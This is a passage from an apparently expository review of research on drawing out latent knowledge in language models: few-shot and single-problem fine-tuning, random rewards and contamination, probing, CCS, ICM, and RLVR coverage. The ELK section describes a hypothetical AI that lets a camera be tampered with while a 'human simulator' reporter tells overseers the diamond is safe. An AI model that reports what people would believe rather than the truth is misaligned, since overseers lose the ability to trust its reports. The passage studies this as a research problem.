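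*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific examples worked far better. Learning an assistant's style evidently does little to bring out mathematical ability, which counts against the idea that a model lacks only style. But 1,000 examples is still a small number, so the result is consistent with the broader inference that a few examples can bring out what a model already knows.

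By 2025 researchers had applied the approach to much harder mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available Alibaba model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written out by a Google model, Gemini Thinking Experimental. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The paper compares the resulting model with others on AIME (a competition for strong American school students), MATH-500 (500 easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions).

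| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| The same model after s1 training | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| A model trained on output from DeepSeek's R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | not disclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

About half the answers in the 1,000 examples were wrong. Yang takes this to mean that the model was learning patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain. Muennighoff and colleagues also raised the AIME score from 50% to 57% without further training, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. This often led it to correct a mistake.

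*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from 817 examples, with scores of 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. The paper proposes that the number of examples a model needs depends on how complete its knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, not on how hard the task is. It notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about twice the size of Llama 2's entire training data.

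These experiments are weaker evidence that the models already had the ability than they seem from the small number of examples. The examples are long demonstrations, so they could have taught the model something new. Finding them also took a lot of work, since Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used other models to discard the ones that were too easy. The model behind s1 had already been trained further after pretraining, so any latent ability may not have come from pretraining. The supervisor for s1 was also a strong reasoning model, so s1 is a poor test of whether a student can surpass its supervisor.

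Yang goes further and argues that no amount of later training can draw out an ability that pretraining never supplied. This is true by definition if "draw out" means revealing an ability the model already has. But the s1 result doesn't show that later training can't add abilities. The model trained on 800,000 examples did much better on AIME, and Yang leaves open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it.

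### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning can work with much less information than demonstrations contain. The model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the known one. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried this with a single problem, which the model attempted 1,024 times at each training step (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025).

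In one of their problems, the model has to find a wind speed, given that the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. The answer supplied was 12.8, slightly wrong because the cube root of 2048 is about 12.7. Training on this problem alone raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, from 36% to about 74%. Training on 1,209 problems did hardly any better. Most of the other problems they tried one at a time gave gains of around 30 points or more, and training on a problem from one branch of mathematics improved results in the others.

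The model had little to learn from the sail problem. Before training, 58% of its attempts already ended in 12.7, and another 6% in the expected answer, 12.8. Within 100 steps it was giving the expected answer almost every time, but its test scores kept rising slowly for more than a thousand steps. By then it had received over a million rewards, but each came from comparing its output with 12.8, so they carried almost no other information about mathematics. The model is also unlikely to have discovered new techniques by practising one problem that it could already nearly solve. Its improvement is therefore better evidence of latent ability than improvement from training on 1,000 long demonstrations.

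It is less clear what the ability was. Wang, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different rewards.

| What training rewarded | Best score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| The supplied answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| A wrong answer, 4 | 57.0% |
| An absurd answer, 929725 | 64.4% |
| Any answer in a readable format, right or wrong | about 65% |
| No answer; training only encouraged varied output | 63.4% |

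The model would almost never have earned a reward for answering 929725, so its improvement in that case presumably came from the part of the training that encourages variety. Rewarding format alone accounted for about 29 points of the gain. Rewarding the supplied answer added about 7 more on MATH-500, and about 6 on average across six mathematics tests.

The untrained model lost few marks merely for presenting right answers badly. Wang, Yang and colleagues checked this by having a second model look for the right answer anywhere in each response, and the untrained model scored 35.8%, practically the same as before. Its failures were more basic. On one problem it copied out the question, repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Learning to finish a solution is in a sense a change of format, but it let the model show mathematics that it could not otherwise show. Still, the 36%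 starting point clearly understated what the model could do, and a low starting point makes any elicitation method look powerful.

Putting the sail problem in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an example, with no training, raised its MATH-500 score from 51% to 75%, while training on the problem brought it to 79%. Training on the sail problem raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is from a different family, only from 41% to 46%. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems did no better, as one would expect if this model had less knowledge to bring out.

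### Random rewards and remembered tests

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from the model and the training procedure.

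It is odd that random rewards have any effect, because on average they should push the model equally in every direction. One possible explanation is that clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, may favor whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in computer code, which works well for it. Other researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and think that the strength of the model explains more.

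The gains from random rewards may instead come from test problems that were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent test, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark chosen to have no overlap with the training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the official report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random or incorrect rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of working problems out.

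This also casts doubt on the single-problem results, since most used the same family of models and the same test. On AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released those models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 4.6% to 9.2% after training on the sail problem. The score doubled, but on a 30-problem test that is a gain of between one and two problems.

Newer evidence weakens the common objection that random rewards help only one family of models. In earlier experiments, Llama and OLMo-2 improved little or got worse, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the score of a version of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems. The training prompts contained no problems, only an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, followed by a string of random tokens. When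 the researchers left out the instruction, the results were very different. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Random rewards are the extreme case of the inference from sample efficiency. They carry no information, so if a model improves when trained on them, whatever produced the improvement must already have been in the model. But this doesn't show whether the model had a skill or a list of remembered answers.

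### Two fixed tokens

The smallest intervention so far fixes only the first two tokens of a model's answer and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this with base models, meaning models straight from pretraining, and let them write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained counterpart.

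To find these openings, the researchers started with the 20 that each model was most likely to produce on 30 practice problems. They sampled 16 answers to each problem after each opening and kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often, so they didn't need to know which answers were correct. Choosing one opening out of 20 gives the model just over four bits of information, and none of that information is mathematical.

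Reinforcement learning appears to have made much the same change. It raised the probability that Olmo would start with this opening from 14% to 65%. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed mostly in the first two tokens, and after the same opening they continued similarly. Longer answers explain only part of the gain. The opening increased the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some openings that led to answers about twice as long scored worse than no fixed opening.

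The word "Okay" works because of the text it appeared with in training. A late stage of Olmo's pretraining included worked reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those texts began with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and trained the model again. Answers that began with "Chicken" were correct 37% of the time, compared with 2% for a model trained on the original text.

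So Olmo already had the ability, but it had not learned it entirely from text written by people. Part of the reasoning that the two tokens brought out came from other models' output, which Olmo's developers had included in its training data. The method's success also depends on the model, and the researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the method only with reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and they accept that longer, multi-stage training might add abilities that no opening can bring out.

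### Measuring stored facts directly

All of this infers latent knowledge from how easily a model improves. Looking inside the network gives a separate check. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and collected 1,000 sampled answers to each. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks the answers:

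K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it gives the answer or its response when asked whether the answer is true. It can also come from the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network as it processes the question and the answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these numbers to tell right answers from wrong ones. The names in its training questions did not appear in the test questions, so the classifier couldn't have learned the tested facts from its training. If scores from the hidden state give a higher K than any score from the output, the model has hidden knowledge.

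One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, its judgments of whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the classifier ranked all eight correctly.

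The classifier did better than every measure of output for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the correct one.

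This measures recognition, which is easier than recall. A student who could pick the right answer from a list but never think of it would also have a high K. But recognizing a fact still requires information about it, and the classifier could get that information only from the model. The models therefore stored much that ordinary sampling could not retrieve.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested the inference's assumption that latent facts are quicker to learn. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the code numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. A model can't work out these codes by reasoning, so it must either have them stored already or be taught them. The researchers counted a code as latent if the model gave it at least once in 50 attempts before fine-tuning.

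The model learned latent codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. After 20 passes it knew 98% of the latent codes and 70% of the others. Latent knowledge predicted faster learning even after the researchers allowed for how often the terms and codes appeared in the medical literature. Fast learning is therefore a sign of latent knowledge, but not a certain one, because fine-tuning also taught the model hundreds of codes that it had shown no sign of knowing. The results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may already have known some of these without producing them in 50 attempts.

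In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 codes from another database and tested it on 379 others that it had previously got wrong. Since the training codes gave no definite information about the test codes, any improvement should have come mostly from codes the model had already stored. The model got only 5.8% of the test codes right at any point, though the rate was higher for latent codes. A few examples can change how a model approaches every mathematics problem, but they do much less to bring out isolated facts.

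### What a few examples can't decide

These models went far beyond the supervisors who labeled their training examples. Training on one slightly wrong answer about a sail doubled a test score. But beating the supervisor means little when the supervisor can be a random number generator. The best human experts are a harder test, and s1's 57% on AIME is well below the strongest students' scores. No result here goes beyond everything people have written, since the competition problems have published solutions and the hidden facts came from Wikidata. A model may have simply retrieved the answers to test questions that leaked into its pretraining data, and if it solved the others with familiar techniques, it was recombining what it had learned.

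The finite-class formula guarantees accuracy only on questions from the same source as the labelled ones, so a few labels alone are unlikely to take a model beyond what its supervisors know. Cunningham's imagined model, which has found a pattern that astronomers missed, could follow the rule "answer as a well-informed astronomer would" or "answer as the observations show". If its supervisors label only positions of Venus that the accepted theory gets right, both rules fit every label, and a million more such labels would not show the model which one to follow. It would follow whichever rule pretraining and the training procedure made easier to reach.

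If only those two rules were left, one label could decide between them, but it would have to be the position observed on a date when the theory's prediction is wrong.

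## Drawing out knowledge without any labels

Supervisors who believe the astronomers' theory can't supply that deciding label, because they would mark the observed position as wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe this problem in both common kinds of training. A model that imitates people may reproduce their errors, and a model that people reward for convincing answers may produce errors those people can't detect. They therefore left out human labels and looked for the answers inside the model.

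Unsupervised elicitation, which draws out a model's knowledge without labels, can bring out only what the model already has. It also needs a way to distinguish what the model knows to be true from everything else it has learned, such as what people believe or like to hear. Researchers have mostly relied on coherence for this, since true statements never contradict each other and false ones often do.

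### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues propose a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They take a set of yes-or-no questions and write out both answers to each, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two must be true. They run the model on both and record its hidden state at the end of each. They then fit a probe, a simple classifier that turns a hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, which is intended to be the probability that the statement is true.

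Gekhman and colleagues trained a similar classifier on answers they knew to be right or wrong. The CCS probe gets no such labels. Its training rewards it for meeting two conditions:

- Consistency: the probabilities of the two statements should add up to 1.
- Confidence: one of the two probabilities should be close to 0.

If p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" statement and p⁻ for the "no" statement, the loss for one question is

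L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Both terms are necessary. If the loss had only the first term, a probe could reach zero loss by answering 0.5 every time, but under the full formula its loss is 0.25. A probe could also reach zero on the second term alone by giving both statements 0, but its full loss would be 1.

The most obvious difference between the two statements is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". To keep the probe from learning this difference, the researchers subtract the average hidden state of the "yes" statements from the hidden state of each one, and do the same for the "no" statements.

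Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts, which began with a series of wrongly answered questions. With these prompts, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But models behaved similarly when the earlier answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The test therefore doesn't clearly show a model giving one answer while representing another internally.

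The two conditions don't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". A probe that gives every true statement 0.1 and every false one 0.9 has the same loss as one with those values swapped. In their tests, the researchers used whichever reading scored better against the true labels, which takes one bit of information from those labels.

A bigger weakness is that other properties besides truth also flip between a statement and its negation. For any property that a question either has or lacks, a probe gets zero loss if it gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Two such properties are "most people would answer yes" and "the professor mentioned in the prompt would answer yes". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 experiments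 by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which CCS easily settled on whether a statement agreed with a character in the prompt, or on the presence of irrelevant extra tokens, instead of on whether the statement was correct. These results contradicted Burns and colleagues, who had expected few features inside a model to behave this way.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to overcome this by requiring more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. If a prompt lists many claims with correct true-or-false labels, a capable model will infer the pattern and predict the next label with confidence, which it can't do if the labels follow no rule.

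For a set D of labelled examples, where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label, the score is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions.

To calculate the first part, the researchers hide each label in turn, put all the other examples in the prompt and record the probability that the pretrained model gives to the hidden label. The second part counts pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two solutions that reach different numerical answers to the same problem. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the penalty for contradictions, the easiest way to make labels predictable is to give every claim the same label.

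In this invented example with four statements, α is 10, and the fourth column gives the probability the model assigns to each label given the other three. Two statements that give different answers to the same sum contradict each other, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labels | 7 × 8 = 56 and 7 × 8 = 54 | 9 × 6 = 54 and 9 × 6 = 56 | Probability of each label | Contradictory pairs | Score |
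|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | true, false | true, false | 0.90 | 0 | −4.2 |
| All true | true, true | true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −6.1 |
| Reversed | false, true | false, true | 0.70 | 0 | −14.3 |
| Mixed | true, false | false, true | 0.40 | 0 | −36.7 |

The correct labels score best. The all-true labels are slightly easier to predict, but their contradictions lower the score by more than this raises it. The reversed labels follow a consistent rule, but they score lower because the model has mostly seen the word "true" next to true statements. CCS doesn't use this association, so it can't identify which of its two groups of statements is the true one. The mixed labels score lower because they follow no rule.

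Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. At 50, the all-true labels would score higher in this example, at −14.3 against −21.1. The researchers also found that maximizing the score left many contradictions in practice, so their search finds and repairs contradictions directly.

Four statements allow only 16 sets of labels, but the real training sets had more than 2,000 examples each, far too many to try every combination. The search therefore builds up the labels one at a time:

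1. It labels a few examples, typically eight, at random.
2. It picks another example, preferably one with a logical link to an example that already has a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given all the others. It can also pick an example again and change its label.
3. If the new label contradicts an earlier one, it tries every consistent combination for the two examples and chooses the one with the highest score.
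4. It keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Suppose the search in the example above has labelled the first three statements correctly and then wrongly labels 9 × 6 = 56 as true. This contradicts the label on 9 × 6 = 54, so the search compares the consistent ways to label the two statements. Marking only 54 as true gives −4.2, and marking only 56 as true gives −36.7. Marking both as false would give −20.4 if the model then predicted each label with a probability of 0.6. The search therefore marks only 54 as true.

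The last step lets the search recover from bad early choices. With the researchers' settings, T falls from 10 at the start to about 1.3 by the thousandth step. The search therefore has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, but only a 2% chance by the thousandth step. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately.

Finally, the researchers fine-tune the pretrained model on the labels it has produced, so that it can answer new questions without the search.

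### Results on benchmarks, blog posts and a chatbot

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three standard datasets, using Llama 3.1 base models. The models had to judge whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct (GSM8K), and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). When asked directly, they judged correctly about 60%, 48% and 50% of the time. After fine-tuning on ICM's labels, they did as well on TruthfulQA and GSM8K as models fine-tuned on the true labels. On Alpaca, they did substantially better than models fine-tuned on human labels.

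The Alpaca result is limited evidence that the model outperformed people, because each training label came from one person, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. The model matched the majority vote more closely than it did when trained on individual labels, but pooling several people's labels also gives this kind of gain. On the other two datasets, the model matched an answer key that people had supplied.

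The author-gender task is better evidence that a model can surpass its supervisors. The model had to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answer didn't depend on anyone's reading of the posts. Five hired annotators averaged 60% accuracy on a sample of the test pairs. The model reached 80% with ICM's labels, the same as with true labels, and did much worse when its prompt contained labels from people. The annotators were experienced readers and writers but not specialists in identifying authors, so we can't infer much from this result about how the model compares with the best human expert.

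ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. This is surprising because random errors did the least harm in the weak-to-strong experiments. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. They made the comparison by putting examples in a prompt, where a model may have less opportunity to average out random errors than in fine-tuning.

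The largest experiment trained a chatbot, using nearly 400,000 pairs of replies from the training of Anthropic's public Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM used the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 of the pairs. The researchers trained a first reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the whole collection. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. The researchers then used each of these two reward models to train a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku by reinforcement learning. The version trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the other.

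Another reward model, the one Anthropic used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, so they didn't directly test whether people preferred the winner's replies. Both versions were far from the state of the art at the time. The public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, beat the version trained with human labels 92% of the time.

A later version of the paper reports that, with 5,000 pairs of replies, ICM slightly outperformed human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on average on the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most reward models scored close to chance, while Claude 4 Sonnet trained on human labels got 66%. Wen and colleagues argue that a method which only draws out existing knowledge will do worse where good labels can teach the model something new. They still expect ICM to do better than human labels once models are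 broadly superhuman at the task. ICM did clearly beat human labels when those were scarce. On Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 unlabelled pairs gave a score 6% higher than 512 human labels did.

ICM also depends on the model already having the concept that people want. In one test, the researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no way to learn of this preference. People would still have to specify what they want and check that the model has interpreted it correctly.

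### Simpler methods and failed reproductions

These results may not depend on ICM's complicated search. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) dropped the predictability score and tried less compute-intensive methods on the same datasets. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label in the prompt brought the model within one percentage point of prompting with true labels. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy to about 61%, compared with 68% for true labels. Fine-tuning a model on its own direct answers, after removing contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on true labels for both datasets, but not for TruthfulQA.

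Another simple method, bootstrapping, puts the model's answers from one round into the prompt as examples for the next. Variants that kept only confident answers, or removed contradictions between rounds, did as well on the gender task as prompts with true labels. The model's direct answers were already about 75% correct, compared with about 65% in Wen and colleagues' study. Prompts in that study ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to output a number. This may explain part of the difference.

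In the TruthfulQA result, some of the model's apparent knowledge may have come from the answer key. ICM's consistency rule for this dataset required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever the answer key gave them the same label. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, one of them obviously wrong. Because the rule requires all three to get the same label, the model can reject the other two without knowing anything about them.

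Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM's results with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, only someone with true labels could have known when to stop. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

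With around 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, true labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less or collapsed. The same post suggests that a larger training run teaches the model new things as well as drawing out what it already knows. ICM has not been tested at that size on these datasets.

These findings strengthen the case that the models had latent knowledge, since even crude methods brought much of it out. But they also mean the benchmarks are too easy to show whether ICM would find the right answer when people have the wrong one.

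### The truth, or what a person would say

The main objection to all these methods is that a coherent set of answers may describe what people believe instead of what is true. If the sums in the four-statement example were replaced with "Bats can see", "Bats are blind", "Lightning can strike the same place twice" and "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", reversing the correct labels would mark popular misconceptions as true. The reversed labels contain no contradictions, and a model that has learned from human writing may predict them from each other very well. The score has no term for truth, so the search will favour whichever rule is easier for the model to follow.

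ICM's success on TruthfulQA is some evidence against this, because the dataset asks about such misconceptions. But experts have corrected those misconceptions in print, so "what a well-informed person would say" matches the truth on these questions, though it would not match on a mistake that nobody has noticed.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard account of this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must represent the tampering internally, even though the people watching would see nothing wrong.

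The developers therefore train a "reporter", an added part of the network that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could learn to answer in two ways. A direct translator works out what is happening in the vault from the internal state and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Both give the same answers when people can tell what is going on, but when a plan fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

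Human labels can't reliably produce a translator. If every label is correct, the two reporters do equally well in training, and if people make mistakes, the simulator does better because it predicts the mistakes too. Training without labels removes this advantage but doesn't favor the translator. A simulator also gives opposite answers to a question and its negation, as CCS requires, and its answers are as consistent with each other as a person's beliefs are.

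A human simulator may also be easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which the simulator is much simpler and faster than a direct translator. One proposed remedy rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since a simulator that uses only the footage gives the same answer however the footage came about. But the simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the footage, so that its answers vary without being more accurate.

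Predicting what people would say is even closer to what pretraining rewards for a language model than in the vault example. But people's beliefs are often inconsistent, and a search that checked many more logical connections might find that the truth is more consistent. That would help less with a theory like the astronomers', which can be wrong and still perfectly coherent.

### Tests under less favourable conditions

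Canavan and colleagues tested such methods on less convenient data. They used CCS, other probes and bootstrapping, which had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. They also tested easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from correct labels on easy questions and then judges hard ones. The easy questions were simple comparisons of numbers.

In the first test, each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, plus a misleading note that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient to the model.

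Features that occur naturally in text did more harm. In one dataset, statements by politicians and others were labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. Although the prompt was about whether a statement was correct, almost every method's answers matched political leaning more closely than correctness. When the prompt was about whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapping matched the comments' toxicity at least as closely as their explicitness.

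A second test used unbalanced training data. Burns and colleagues had balanced the answers in their datasets, but a developer looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless ones. This imbalance could be a serious problem for CCS. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "yes" statement is true and every "no" statement is false, so subtracting each group's average also removes the difference between true and false. CCS did get much worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct, but it did as well as usual or better when they were all incorrect, even though the same reasoning applies.

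For the commands, the researchers measured how often a method ranked a random harmless sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless, no method that used those sequences exceeded 0.75. Easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use them, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

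The third test mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions scores near the middle. The researchers measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the mathematics. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike and close to 100% if it is confident only about the mathematics. The share was below 60% for every method, including some that judged the mathematics well. In their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, and that some probes had only learned to tell mathematics from politics.

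Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines up to 256 probes, in the hope that at least some track the truth. The second trains a single probe to satisfy the CCS conditions on the hard questions and to fit correct labels on the easy ones. They also tried both together, giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions. Some of these methods helped in some tests, but none helped reliably. One kind of combined probe avoided the political trap but failed on the news comments.

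Both remedies have a weakness that adding more probes or more easy labels wouldn't fix. Weighting probes by their agreement with the majority favors whatever feature most of them have picked up, even if that feature isn't truth, just as a vote among people favors a shared misconception. Labels on easy questions can rule out political leaning, which gives wrong answers to those questions, but not a human simulator, because people answer easy questions correctly.

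The tests did not include ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with politics is artificial. Still, they could detect these failures only because they had the correct answers. As a real use, they give the example of catching AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A developer would have no correct answers to check against in that case, so a method that had found the wrong feature could appear to work until it failed catastrophically.

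## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or reveals it

For some questions, a program can tell whether an answer is right even if no person knew the answer beforehand. It can run code on test cases, multiply two proposed factors to see if they give the original number, or check every line of a formal proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program as the supervisor. The model attempts each problem several times, the program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the correct attempts.

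The supervisor's knowledge then does not directly limit what the model can learn. A program that compares predictions with new observations would accept a correct prediction of Venus's position even if astronomers disagreed with it. Most experiments, like the one with the sail problem, only compare the model's final answer with one that people have already worked out, so they can test whether training adds ability only on questions that people can already answer.

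Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI systems will become superhuman by learning mainly from what happens when they act. David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton wrote the essay on the "bitter lesson". TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports their argument that progress based only on human data is slowing. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the idea to the bitter lesson and notes that reinforcement learning was already used to build both the Go program AlphaGo and recent "reasoning" language models.

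AlphaZero's success supports their argument, but AlphaZero could learn from the result of every game, and even a program that plays randomly against itself wins some of the time. A language model may fail at a hard problem on every attempt and learn nothing from it. Whether experience can take language models past human knowledge therefore depends partly on whether reinforcement learning gives them new abilities or only makes them use their existing ones more often.

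### Coverage and pass@k

Most of the studies in this debate use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. If r is an attempt's reward, r̄ the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation, training gives the attempt a weight of

A = (r − r̄) / σ.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful texts more probable and the failed ones less probable.

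If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the rewards on that problem then teach the model nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G independent attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

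1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

For 16 attempts, this is 28% if p is 2%, but only 0.16% if p is one in 10,000.

So a lot depends on coverage, the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers before any further training. Researchers usually estimate it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

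| Chance of success per attempt | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% |

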